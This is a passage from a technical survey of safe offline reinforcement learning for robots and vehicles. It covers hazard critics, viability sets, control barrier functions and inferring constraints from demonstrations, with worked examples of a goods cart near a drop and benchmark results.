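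Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, showed how to estimate the values from a fixed log instead. Their method, FISOR, aims for a hard constraint. They argue that a cost critic suits this aim badly because costs are never negative, so a perfectly safe state has a cost value of exactly zero, which a neural network rarely outputs. A hazard critic gives safe states negative values, which leaves room for error. When they replaced the hazard critic with a cost critic on eight simulated robot tasks, the average reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03, and the controller exceeded the cost limit on two of the tasks.

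### Learning the worst case from recorded steps

The hazard critic learns from single steps, like the critics for reward and cost, but its target takes a maximum where theirs takes a sum:

$$Q_h(s,a)=\gamma\max\{V_h(s'),\,h(s)\}+(1-\gamma)\,h(s),\qquad V_h(s')=\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')$$

The equation takes a maximum because the worst violation from now on is either the present one or the worst one still to come. The discount factor rules out false solutions. *CrossSafe* (2026), which concerns learned safety filters for robots, gives the undiscounted equation with the signs reversed, so that positive values mean safety. In the sign convention used here, a critic that gave every state the same high value would satisfy the undiscounted equation, even though it would mark every state as infeasible. The term $(1-\gamma)h(s)$ removes such solutions by making each value depend on the safety of the state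 itself.

Taking the minimum over $a'$ can select an untried action because its hazard estimate is too low, just as maximizing reward can select one because its reward estimate is too high. An untried swerve at the ledge could then appear to save a cart that is certain to fall.

Zheng and colleagues avoid this with expectile regression, which implicit Q-learning also uses. They train a separate network for $V_h(s)$ on recorded actions only, with the loss

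$$L(u)=\bigl|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u>0)\bigr|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)$$

When $\tau=0.9$, recorded actions that are safer than the current estimate of $V_h$ count nine times as much as more dangerous ones. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state have a hazard value of 25 and the other half −1. The ordinary average is 12, but the expectile is 1.6 for $\tau=0.9$ and −0.74 for $\tau=0.99$, and it approaches the minimum of −1 as $\tau$ approaches 1.

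The best recorded action limits how accurate the estimate can be. If no driver ever braked hard, the critic will rate the hazard as unavoidable well before it is.

### How long the warning lasts

A log with 0/1 costs contains no distances, so someone has to choose the values of $h$. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets $h=-1$ for a safe state and $h=25$ for a violation, with $\gamma=0.99$. These numbers determine how early the critic can classify a state as infeasible.

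Consider a path on which every action leads to the same harm. At the violation, the value is 25. One step earlier it is $-(1-\gamma)+25\gamma$, and each further step back repeats the calculation with the value just obtained. This gives, $k$ steps before the harm,

$$V_h=26\gamma^k-1$$

The true worst case is 25 all along the path, but the discounted value $k$ steps before the violation is $26\gamma^k-1$, which shrinks towards −1 as $k$ grows. For $\gamma=0.99$, it is positive only in the last 324 steps. Before that, the critic classifies the state as feasible although harm is certain. With a violation value of 1 instead of 25, the discounted value is $2\gamma^k-1$, which is positive only in the last 68 steps.

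Whether 68 steps are enough depends on how many steps the controller takes per second. The cart's fall can be unavoidable for almost 2 seconds before it happens. At ten steps per second, 68 steps cover 6.8 seconds, which is more than enough. At a hundred steps per second, they cover only 0.68 seconds, and the critic would miss more than half of the time in which the fall is unavoidable. Designers should work out the longest time between harm becoming unavoidable and the harm itself, convert it to steps, and choose $\gamma$ and the violation value to cover it.

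A larger violation value has two other effects.

A larger violation value lowers the risk at which the critic classes an action as infeasible. The critic is trained with a squared error, so when the outcome of an action is partly luck, it learns the average outcome rather than the worst case. With a violation value of 25, and ignoring discounting, an action with probability $p$ of immediate harm has the value $26p-1$, which is positive, and therefore infeasible, only when $p$ exceeds about 3.8%. The cart's short route, with its 1% chance of a fall, gets −0.74 and counts as feasible, although a hard constraint by definition allows no such risk. The route would count as infeasible only with a violation value above 99. With a violation value of 1, any action with a risk below 50% would count as feasible.

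It also causes false alarms when the logs come from careless operators. In the example above, the expectile for $\tau=0.9$ was 1.6, so the critic would mark the state as infeasible even though half the recorded actions avoided harm. With a violation value of 25, this happens once about 26% of the recorded actions lead straight to harm. With a value of 1, it takes more than 90%. Raising $\tau$ to 0.99 moves the 26% threshold to about 80%, but the estimate then relies on fewer recorded actions. This agrees with the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, in which a larger $\tau$ gave a less cautious policy.

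### What to do in each kind of state

Once the critic has divided the states, FISOR needs no multiplier to trade reward against danger. Its policy imitates recorded actions with weights that depend on the state:

$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}\exp(\alpha_1A_r(s,a))&\text{if }V_h(s)\le0\text{ and }Q_h(s,a)\le0\\0&\text{if }V_h(s)\le0\text{ and }Q_h(s,a)>0\\\exp(-\alpha_2A_h(s,a))&\text{if }V_h(s)>0\end{cases}$$

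The advantages $A_r=Q_r-V_r$ and $A_h=Q_h-V_h$ measure how much an action's reward or hazard exceeds the value of the state. The parameters $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ control how strongly the weights differ. In a feasible state, the policy imitates the most rewarding of the actions that keep the machine feasible. In an infeasible state, it imitates the least hazardous actions, regardless of reward.

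The second rule matters because many benchmark tasks continue after a violation, so the machine can still limit the damage. When Zheng and colleagues removed the rule on six tasks with a simulated car, the car exceeded the cost limit on five. On one task, the cost rose from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit.

When $h$ can only be −1 or 25, however, the critic does not distinguish mild violations from severe ones. The cart at 1.5 m that can no longer stop in time falls after 0.75 seconds at 2 m/s if it coasts, or after 1 second at 1 m/s if it brakes. The critic ranks braking higher only because discounting gives later harm less weight. It would rank the actions wrongly if a gentle collision now would prevent a violent one later. A graded $h$, such as one that grows with impact speed, would avoid this, but few logs record severity.

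FISOR's policy is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in stages to produce an action. At run time it generates 16 candidate actions, and the controller executes the one with the lowest hazard value. On 26 tasks from the DSRL benchmark, with cost limits of 10 for Safety Gymnasium and 5 for the rest, FISOR stayed within the limit on every task using the same settings throughout. None of the six methods it was compared with did so.

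That caution reduces reward, partly because the last step picks the safest candidate even when all 16 are safe. Keswani and colleagues changed this step in FOCAL, a method published in November 2026. FOCAL keeps FISOR's division of the states, but in a feasible state its controller first discards candidates with a positive hazard value and then picks the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward. It also trains two hazard critics and uses the higher, more pessimistic estimate.

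The training of the policy differs too. FISOR's weights are exponential, so small errors in the critics can have large effects. With $\alpha_1=3$, overestimating an advantage by 1 multiplies the weight of that action by 20. FOCAL instead moves the policy's action $\hat a$ directly towards higher reward or lower hazard, while keeping it close to the recorded action $a$:

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_rQ_r(s,\hat a)\ \text{ if feasible},\qquad \|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_hQ_h(s,\hat a)\ \text{ if infeasible}$$

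FOCAL's policy is a conditional variational autoencoder, which generates an action in one pass. Running a simulated walking robot for 1,000 steps took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR, which matters for machines that have to react quickly.

Keswani and colleagues compared the methods on 26 tasks with the same limits as Zheng and colleagues. These limits are stricter than most in the earlier benchmark table, so the older methods' costs are higher here.

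| Method | Safety Gymnasium: reward, cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all trajectories | 0.49, 7.67 | 0.72, 10.58 | 0.40, 3.21 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.52, 12.58 | 0.71, 10.63 | 0.59, 7.48 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.61, 3.65 | 0.63, 2.09 | 0.25, 1.45 |
| FISOR | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 |
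| FOCAL | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 |

FOCAL stayed within the cost limit on all 26 tasks and recovered much of the reward that FISOR gave up on the robot tasks. In the driving simulator, it earned no more reward than FISOR and incurred almost three times the cost. Both methods still give up a lot of reward on some tasks. In a task where a swimming robot must obey a speed limit, FISOR earned −0.04 and FOCAL 0.13, while LSPC earned 0.62 and used 62% of the permitted cost.

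The hazard critic behind these results makes many mistakes. On three tasks, Keswani and colleagues examined every step that preceded a violation in the same episode. FOCAL's critic had classified the chosen action as feasible at 12.5% to 25.7% of these steps. Some of those classifications may have been right, since the controller could still have avoided the violation at that point and then made a mistake later. Keswani and colleagues do not claim that their method guarantees safety at every step.

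### Replacing the value with a yes-or-no answer

In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Wang and Zhang object to discounted hazard values altogether. As the path calculation showed, the values shrink as the harm gets further away, so small fitting errors can flip their sign, and zero is no longer the exact boundary between feasible and infeasible states.

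Their method, MoViL, learns a series of sets. The set $\mathcal K_0$ contains every state without a violation. Each later set keeps only the states from which some action leads safely back into the set before it:

$$\mathcal K_{k+1}=\{s\in\mathcal K_k:\text{ some action leads from }s\text{ into }\mathcal K_k\text{ with certainty}\}$$

The set $\mathcal K_k$ therefore contains the states from which the machine can stay safe for at least $k$ more steps. At ten steps per second, the state of the cart moving at 2 m/s, 1.5 m from the edge, is removed at about the tenth round, because even under full braking the cart goes over the edge after one second. As $k$ grows, the sets shrink towards the feasible states. The method uses no discounting, and every training label is 0 or 1 however far in the future the harm is.

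When working from a log, MoViL trains a network in each round to predict whether a recorded step avoided a violation and ended in the set of states kept in the previous round. It keeps a state if the network estimates that at least 10% of the recorded actions there met both conditions. A wrongly removed state never returns, and losing it can cause MoViL to remove the states that lead to it. Wang and Zhang therefore always keep a state in round $k$ if the log shows at least $k$ safe steps after it.

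The sets were checked against a grid calculation for a simulated car that drives at constant speed past a round obstacle. FISOR wrongly rejected 5.5% of the safe states, and MoViL 0.6%. A large violation value or a moderate $\tau$ would cause such errors. MoViL's boundary is more accurate, but it accepted 0.4% of the unsafe states, while FISOR accepted none and so made only harmless errors.

At run time, MoViL proposes an action using a policy that imitates the highest-reward fifth of the low-cost trajectories. Another network estimates the probability that the action leads safely into the learned set. If the estimate is below 0.99, the controller instead picks the action with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates. The threshold makes the tolerated risk explicit, whereas with a hazard critic it is implicit in the violation value. The cart's short route has a 99% chance of staying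 safe, which is exactly the threshold.

On 17 benchmark tasks with a cost limit of 10, MoViL never exceeded the limit. Its reward was 0.56 on Bullet-Safety-Gym, at 4% of the permitted cost, and 0.58 on MetaDrive, at 3%. FISOR's rewards were 0.43 and 0.40, and it exceeded the limit on one driving task. On the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, MoViL's cloned policy earned the highest reward when it ran without the safety check based on the learned sets, but its average cost was close to the limit. Most of the performance therefore comes from choosing good trajectories to copy, and the safety check removes most of the remaining cost for a modest loss of reward.

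### Correcting actions at run time

MoViL either accepts an action or replaces it. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function $B(s)$ that is positive when the machine has room to spare and negative in unsafe states, the reverse of the sign used for $h$. The controller must keep

$$\dot B+\kappa(B)\ge0$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. The machine may use up its margin, but more and more slowly as the margin approaches zero.

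For the cart, $B$ can be the distance to the edge minus the stopping distance, $B=d-v^2/2$. If the designers choose $\kappa(B)=B$, the condition limits the acceleration to $B/v-1$. At 2 m/s and 4 m from the edge, the cart may hold its speed but not increase it. At 3 m it has to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, and at 2 m it has to brake fully. When the ordinary controller's action falls outside these limits, a filter replaces it with the nearest permitted action. The filter finds that action by solving a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve fast enough for real-time control.

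*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) learns $B$ from a log. Its training target is the feasible Bellman update with the signs reversed. It trains a single network for states, without a separate critic for actions, and uses expectile regression to favour the safer recorded outcomes. If the machine's behaviour is partly random, this setup can overestimate a state's safety by attributing a lucky outcome to a good action. The filter also needs a model of how each command affects the machine's motion, which *V-OCBF* trains on the same log and uses only at run time.

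In a simulated vehicle task with one obstacle, a cloned controller completed 48.9% of episodes safely. Adding the V-OCBF filter raised this to 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for FISOR. The filter also raised the reward from 20 to 55 by preventing crashes that would have reduced it. With the true equations of motion instead of the learned model, the safe completion rate was 99.5%. Training the barrier through the learned model lowered the rate to 94.6%, because the model then had to predict the effects of actions missing from the log.

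About one episode in 58 still ended badly with the full method. The theory guarantees safety only if the barrier and the model of motion are exact. If the learned barrier overestimates the cart's room by half a metre, a cart travelling at 2 m/s starts to brake fully only when it has 1.5 m left, too late to stop in time. Tayal and colleagues say that the learned barrier is not a verified safety certificate.

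### Does state-wise safety beat a limit on average cost?

Zheng and colleagues argue that hard constraints suit dangerous machines better than limits on average cost, and the benchmark results seem to support them. FISOR and FOCAL stay within limits that most competing methods exceed. Average-cost methods were also sensitive to the limit Zheng and colleagues chose, and a stricter limit sometimes led to a higher final cost.

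But the benchmark scores the average cost of an episode, as Keswani and colleagues point out, so a method can pass while violating the constraint many times. On a walking robot with a speed limit, FISOR passed with a cost of 0.97 times the limit of 10, or nearly ten units per episode. A hard constraint would require zero cost. The results show that these methods control average cost well, but not that the machines were safe at every step.

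The competitors' results were also uneven. On the same walking robot, batch-constrained Q-learning with a Lagrange multiplier had no violations and scored 0.80, more than FOCAL's 0.72 or FISOR's 0.57. On a simulated car task, COptiDICE also had no violations and scored 0.92, compared with 0.83 for FOCAL and 0.73 for FISOR. Hu and colleagues' transformer, which constrains total cost, met a limit of 10 on all 38 benchmark tasks. State-wise methods have a large advantage over older average-cost methods, but an advantage over the best recent ones is unproven.

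The better approach also depends on the hazard. Whether the cart can stop in time follows from its speed and position, so a feasible region describes the danger well, and a limit on average cost would permit falls that braking could prevent. By contrast, no action on the short route removes its 1% risk. A hard constraint forbids that route, and if every route carried some risk, no state would be feasible and the constraint could not guide the choice of route. The site's managers need a limit on the accident rate for risks like this.

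### A hazard critic as the cost

The two approaches can be combined. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a hazard critic on human driving and used its output as the cost in a constrained problem. Five professional test drivers made more than 300 runs towards a stationary obstacle in a production car. For every recorded state, Jiang and colleagues computed $h$ from the distance to the obstacle and the car's stability, so a car that avoided the obstacle by going into a skid still counted as unsafe.

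The learned infeasible region extended further ahead of the obstacle when the speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s, as the cart's stopping distance would suggest. The penalty was zero wherever the critic's value was zero or negative and rose to 1 as the value increased. Jiang and colleagues then trained a steering policy by trial and error in a simulator, using a Lagrange multiplier to limit the total penalty. The policy passed the obstacle and returned safely to its lane in every test. A policy trained with $h$ itself as the penalty, which reflected only the present state, did so in 70% of tests. Neither policy hit the obstacle, but the second sometimes left the road or turned too far afterwards. This suggests that the earlier penalty helped the first policy avoid a manoeuvre it couldn't recover from.

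These drivers took risks on purpose, and about 35% of the trajectories in the training data ended in a collision. Ordinary logs contain far fewer violations. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this situation.

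## Can a penalty be inferred from what careful people avoid?

The methods described so far need a cost for every recorded step or a function $h(s)$ that measures danger. Most human logs contain neither. Suppose the goods cart's log holds only trips on the long route and nobody has marked the drop on a map. The designers know that the short route earns 10 and the long route 8. If competent drivers always passed up the extra 2, something may have ruled out the short route.

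Inverse constrained reinforcement learning automates this inference. Given a known reward and demonstrations assumed to respect unknown constraints, it searches for constraints that would explain the demonstrators' choices. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but in the real world a lion occupies it. The simulator contains no lion, so a controller trained there takes the lower bridge. The expert takes the longer way, and from that choice an algorithm can infer that the lower bridge is off limits, without learning why.

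A cloned controller would also avoid the lion, but designers can reuse a learned constraint with another task or machine. Anwar and colleagues report that their constraints carried over to simulated agents with different bodies and rewards.

### From avoided routes to forbidden ones

Anwar and colleagues build on a method that Scobee and Sastry published in 2020. It assumes that actions have predictable results and that people choose high-reward trajectories more often than low-reward ones, though not always. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

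$$p(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z_C},\qquad Z_C=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\beta r(\tau')}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau')$$

Here $C$ is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, and $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory $\tau$ avoids them all and 0 otherwise. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose high-reward trajectories. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best one. This is the maximum-entropy model, which assumes no pattern in people's choices beyond their preference for reward.

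The method looks for the set $C$ that makes the logged demonstrations most probable. A set that forbids any demonstrated step gives the log a probability of zero, so the method rules it out. For all other sets, the numerators are the same and only $Z_C$ differs. $Z_C$ shrinks most when $C$ removes high-reward trajectories that nobody took. The algorithm therefore starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the state-action pair that most raises the log's probability. A regularization term that penalizes each addition keeps the set small.

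With $\beta=1$ and no constraint, a driver would choose the cart's long route on only 12% of trips, so three long trips in a row would happen about once in 590 tries. With $\beta=0.1$, a driver would choose the long route 45% of the time even without a constraint, and three in a row would happen about once in 11 tries. If the short route is forbidden, all three trips are certain to be long. The same log is therefore strong evidence of a constraint only if the drivers choose well.

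Suppose there is also a slow detour that earns 2 and that nobody uses. Once the short route is forbidden, the model with $\beta=1$ already gives the long route a probability of 99.75%, so forbidding the detour too would barely improve the model's fit to the logged choices. The algorithm therefore leaves the detour open, even if it runs beside a worse drop. This does no harm until someone closes the long route and the cart takes the detour.

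A single bad trip causes a different problem. If a driver took the short route on one of a thousand logged trips, any constraint that forbids that route gives the whole log a probability of zero. Some versions tolerate such trips by allowing the demonstrators a small average penalty. Others account for chance in the machine's surroundings. Liu and colleagues' survey describes one that forbids an action only when its probability of leading to an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. That method could forbid the cart's short route only if the threshold were below 1%.

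### Why the usual training loop needs a simulator

An algorithm can't test state-action pairs one at a time when positions and speeds vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues replace the set $C$ with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, which outputs a number near 1 for a permitted action and near 0 for a forbidden one. For a whole trajectory, $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product over its steps. The network learns by following the gradient of the log-likelihood,

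$$\nabla\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log\zeta(\tau_i)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\zeta}\bigl[\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\bigr]$$

where $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ are the demonstrations and $\pi_\zeta$ is the best policy under the current constraint. The first term raises $\zeta$ on the steps that people took. The second lowers it on the steps that the current policy takes. Where people and policy do the same thing the two terms roughly cancel, so $\zeta$ falls mainly where the policy does something that people avoid.

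Training alternates between the policy and the network. In the first round nothing is forbidden, so the cart's policy takes the short route, and the network lowers $\zeta$ there. The algorithm then trains a new policy, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a very small limit on the cost $1-\zeta$. This policy takes the long route. Its trips match the drivers', so the constraint stops changing. An extra term pushes $\zeta$ towards 1 everywhere, because the network could otherwise fit the demonstrations by forbidding everything outside them.

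The second term of the gradient is an average over trips that the current policy would make. Every change to $\zeta$ changes that policy, so the algorithm has to keep running it to collect new trips. Anwar and colleagues reweight each batch of trips so they can use it for several updates, and collect more when the old and new policies differ too much. They also train each policy by trial and error. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on the real site the first round would send the cart along the drop.

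### Comparing safe recordings with better-paid ones

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) presents ICSDICE, a method that doesn't need the simulator. It uses two fixed sets of recordings, one from experts who respected the constraint and one from other policies that may have broken it.

It relies on the fact that no safe policy earns more than the best safe policy. If the experts are optimal, any pattern of behaviour that earns more must break the constraint somewhere. ICSDICE looks for such patterns by reweighting the recorded steps, much as COptiDICE does, with a term that keeps the result close to the data:

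$$\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]-\beta_r\,D(\rho\,\|\,\rho_O)$$

$\rho$ is how often a policy visits each state and action, $\rho_O$ is the same quantity for the log, and $D$ measures the difference between them. The maximisation covers only visit frequencies that some policy could produce and that the current constraint allows. If the resulting policy earns more than the experts did, at least one step that it takes and no expert took must carry a penalty.

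For the cart, the second set of recordings would have to include short trips. Giving those trips more weight in the log produces an average above 8, so some part of the short route must be forbidden. But the reward doesn't identify which part, because a penalty at the entrance to the route explains the log as well as a penalty along the drop. Preferring small constraints doesn't determine which is right either. If the site later opened a second entrance to the route, only the penalty along the drop would protect the cart.

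ICSDICE learns little if everyone in the log was careful. It learns to forbid driving beside the drop by comparing the experts' trips with shorter, higher-reward trips that took that route, so the log must contain some of those.

### What an optimal trajectory implies about its limits

Control engineers have another way to infer constraints, which uses safe demonstrations alone. It relies on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that an optimal solution to a constrained problem normally satisfies. For a trajectory that maximises reward while keeping $c(s_t,a_t)\le0$ at every step, they require the following:

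- The trajectory respects the constraint.
- Each step has a multiplier $\lambda_t\ge0$.
- The product $\lambda_t c(s_t,a_t)$ is zero, so a multiplier can be positive only where the trajectory touches the limit.
- The gradient of the Lagrangian is zero, which means that no small change to the trajectory would raise the reward except one that the machine's motion or the constraint rules out.

Suppose a driver earns reward equal to the cart's speed $v$, may not exceed an unknown limit $\theta$, and holds a steady 2 m/s. The Lagrangian is $-v+\lambda(v-\theta)$, and its derivative with respect to $v$ is $-1+\lambda$, which is zero only if $\lambda=1$. Since $\lambda$ is positive, the driver must be exactly at the limit, so $\theta=2$. One observation of safe driving is therefore enough to find the limit.

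*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) tested this on four simulated machines, with the form of the constraint known except for one number. The method used a single trajectory per machine to learn how the machine moves and to estimate the missing number. The estimate was exact for a quadcopter avoiding a sphere. For a swimming robot, the estimated obstacle radius was 0.22 instead of 0.20. For a running robot that was not supposed to go further back than −3, the estimated limit was −2.98.

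For a four-legged robot with the same limit of −3, the estimate was −2.05, which forbids some safe ground. ICSDICE, given the same form of constraint and additional data, estimated −3.99, which permits almost a full unit of forbidden ground. For the running robot it estimated −1.23, which errs on the safe side.

### Making unsafe examples without unsafe driving

Designers often don't know the form of the constraint. In that case, Zhang and colleagues use a method called Counterfactual KKT to train a neural network $\hat c(s,a)$ whose output is positive for forbidden steps.

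The KKT conditions apply only at the demonstrations, and all of those are safe. To get examples of forbidden behaviour, the method changes the recorded actions and estimates what would have happened:

1. A network learns from the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. A second network learns how much reward the experts went on to earn from each state.
3. The algorithm picks stretches of 24 recorded steps and makes 64 copies of each, with random noise added to every action.
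4. The first network predicts where each copy would lead. The algorithm adds up the reward along the way and the value of the final state, then does the same for the unaltered actions.
5. It keeps the copies that earn more than the original and trains $\hat c$ to be positive on average along them.

The justification is a lemma. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that any safe continuation from $s$ can earn, or $-\infty$ if there is none. Suppose that the expert's trajectory is the best of all safe trajectories, and that an altered sequence of $H$ actions starts from one of its states. If

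$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h)+\gamma^H V^*(s_H)$$

exceeds what the expert earned from that state onwards, the altered sequence breaks the constraint in at least one of its $H$ steps.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose none of the $H$ steps breaks the constraint. If no safe continuation exists, the total is $-\infty$ and cannot exceed the expert's. If one exists, the altered steps followed by the best safe continuation form a completely safe trajectory that earns more than the expert's, which contradicts the assumption that the expert's was the best.

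The lemma requires globally optimal experts, the true reward, exact predictions of motion and exact values. The algorithm uses learned approximations of the predictions and values. Zhang and colleagues treat the lemma as a guide for choosing examples and don't claim that its assumptions hold in practice.

Suppose a driver habitually brakes earlier than necessary. A policy that copies the driver but brakes a little later is still safe and gets more reward, so the algorithm trains $\hat c$ to forbid the later braking. The algorithm therefore wrongly treats any improvement it finds on human inefficiency as a hazard.

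The predictions of motion may also be poor, because the noise changes the commands greatly and the network that predicts the results was trained only on expert driving. On the robots, the noise had a standard deviation of 2, while actions had to stay between −1 and 1. After clipping, more than 60% of the altered commands would be at one extreme or the other.

Another error may even help. Suppose an altered trip leaves the cart 1.5 m from the edge at 2 m/s. The cart has not fallen yet, so no step has broken the constraint, but no safe continuation exists. The lemma does not rule out this trip, and the learned value network, which was trained only on safe states, will probably assign this state an ordinary value. If the algorithm keeps the trip, it will forbid some states from which the cart can no longer stop.

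The remaining loss terms use the demonstrations. They keep $\hat c$ at or below zero on recorded steps, discourage it from going far below, and apply the KKT conditions to each step separately. When Zhang and colleagues applied the conditions to whole trajectories instead, training broke down numerically. Applying them to each step separately loses the connection between steps, such as the cart's need to brake now because of an edge it will reach later.

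### Tests of Counterfactual KKT

The demonstrations in these tests came from software rather than people. In four simulated mazes, a route planner found a safe path and an automatic controller followed it. Counterfactual KKT learned from about 30,000 demonstration steps per maze. ICSDICE also received 7,000 steps from worse policies that may have entered the forbidden areas.

Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions as the area in both divided by the area in either. The mean overlap was 0.707 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE. The gap was largest for a circular obstacle, where the overlap was 0.815 and 0.428, respectively.

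For each method, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as unsafe. If the true unsafe region also covered 15% of the maze, an overlap of 0.707 would mean finding 83% of that region, and 0.425 would mean finding 60%. The test measures whether a method can locate a hazard when the share of the maze to mark as unsafe is set in advance.

A planner then used the learned maps to reach a goal. It spent 14% to 21% of its time in forbidden areas with the ICSDICE maps and 4% to 9% with the Counterfactual KKT maps. Its return was lower with the Counterfactual KKT maps in all four mazes, but close to the return of a planner with the true map. The higher returns with ICSDICE came largely from crossing forbidden areas. In one maze, the planner reached the goal slightly less often with the Counterfactual KKT maps, succeeding from an average of 17.7 of 20 starting points, compared with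 18.3 with the ICSDICE maps.

The harder tests used five tasks with simulated bodies, each with a constraint that the learner had to discover. The table gives the average number of steps that violated the constraint in each 1,000-step episode.

| Body and hidden constraint | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Return compared with ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | Lower (1,130 against 1,257) |
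| Four-legged robot, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | Higher (2,449 against 2,265) |
| Hopping robot, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | Higher (454 against 420) |
| Running robot, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | Lower |
| Two-legged walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | Lower |

The reductions are large, ranging from 34.6% to 96.8%, but the walker still broke its speed limit in about one of every 14 steps. SMODICE, an imitation method adapted to produce a constraint, had only 37.6 violations on that task, but its return was much lower.

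Two of the tasks also suit the method unusually well. The four-legged robot in the first row and the walker earn reward for forward speed, which the hidden constraint limits. An altered trajectory that earns more will usually be faster, and so over the limit. On two other tasks, violations took longer to appear because an action changes the hopping robot's foot angle and the running robot's position only gradually. For the running robot, none of the altered trajectories that the algorithm kept broke the position limit at the first step, but 83% were over it by the last.

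Across the five tasks, at least 92% of the altered trajectories that the algorithm kept contained a real violation. This supports the lemma as a practical guide, though only for demonstrators built to maximise the same reward the algorithm used.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the constraint with each source of evidence alone. With only the altered trajectories, the network ranked states well, but its threshold was so low that it rejected every step in the benchmark's mixed-quality data. With only the KKT conditions, it usually accepted too many steps. With both, it came closer to the true share of acceptable steps but still accepted too few on all five tasks.

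On the running robot, the learned constraint ranked safe and unsafe states almost perfectly, but the controller still had 54 violations per episode. Part of the problem must therefore be how the controller learned from the constraint. Zhang and colleagues removed the steps that the constraint marked as unsafe and trained a policy on the rest.

The constraint was learned from safe demonstrations only, but the training data for the controllers on the five bodies included 200,000 steps from policies that may have broken it. Designers whose log contains only careful driving could learn a constraint this way, but the experiments don't show how well a controller trained on that log alone would perform.

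### A test with human demonstrators

For *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four Safety Gymnasium tasks. In each demonstration, a person steered a simulated robot with a keyboard and never incurred a cost.

Their method, SafeQIL, doesn't try to recover the constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros object that the product $\zeta(\tau)$ judges whole trajectories too harshly. If the network gives each of 300 steps a 99% chance of being permitted, the trajectory as a whole gets only 5%. They work with single states instead. A classifier $\phi(s)$ estimates the probability that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones, and the reward becomes

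$$R(s,a)=\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+(1-\phi(s))\log\phi(s)$$

The controller receives the ordinary reward in a familiar state. In an unfamiliar state, $\log\phi(s)$ acts as a hazard penalty, which is about −0.7 when $\phi=0.5$ and −4.6 when $\phi=0.01$. The algorithm also lowers the value of any action in an unfamiliar state if that value exceeds the value of the action people took in the most similar demonstrated state. This discourages the controller from leaving familiar states for a large reward but still gives it an incentive to return.

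SafeQIL needs a simulator because it learns by trial and error as well as from demonstrations. The next table compares it with the human demonstrators and with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that did not account for the constraint.

| Task | People: reward, cost | SafeQIL: reward, cost | No constraint: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 11.39, 0 | 5.27, 34.22 | 27.47, 49.15 |
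| Circle within a boundary | 24.28, 0 | 27.06, 29.28 | 58.81, 392.20 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.11, 0 | −3.81, 70.11 | 19.49, 299.27 |
| Push a box with a car | 7.46, 0 | −0.62, 57.20 | 1.50, 245.36 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 93%, but the cost stayed well above the human demonstrators' zero. Its reward was also negative on the two car tasks. Forty demonstrations probably don't cover enough arrangements of obstacles for the classifier to distinguish dangerous states from safe ones that nobody happened to visit.

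The methods that infer an explicit constraint had trouble with the same data. With one group of settings, the method of Anwar and colleagues had a cost of 62.60 on the first task, compared with 60.99 for its underlying algorithm without a constraint. A variant that learns a probability distribution over constraints did very well on the circle task, where the hazard was a simple boundary, with a cost of 5.49 and a reward of 26.29. On the button task, the same variant reduced the cost to 34.65, but its reward fell to −14.12.

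### Other explanations for the same log

The inference assumes that people would have taken the higher-reward action if they could. Liu and colleagues defend the maximum-entropy model as a way to represent bounded rationality, the tendency to settle for a satisfactory choice instead of searching for the best one. In the model, mistakes are random and become less likely as the reward lost increases. Habits, however, are systematic. If every driver takes the long route because it passes the canteen, the model would infer a constraint on the short route, and more trips would strengthen that inference.

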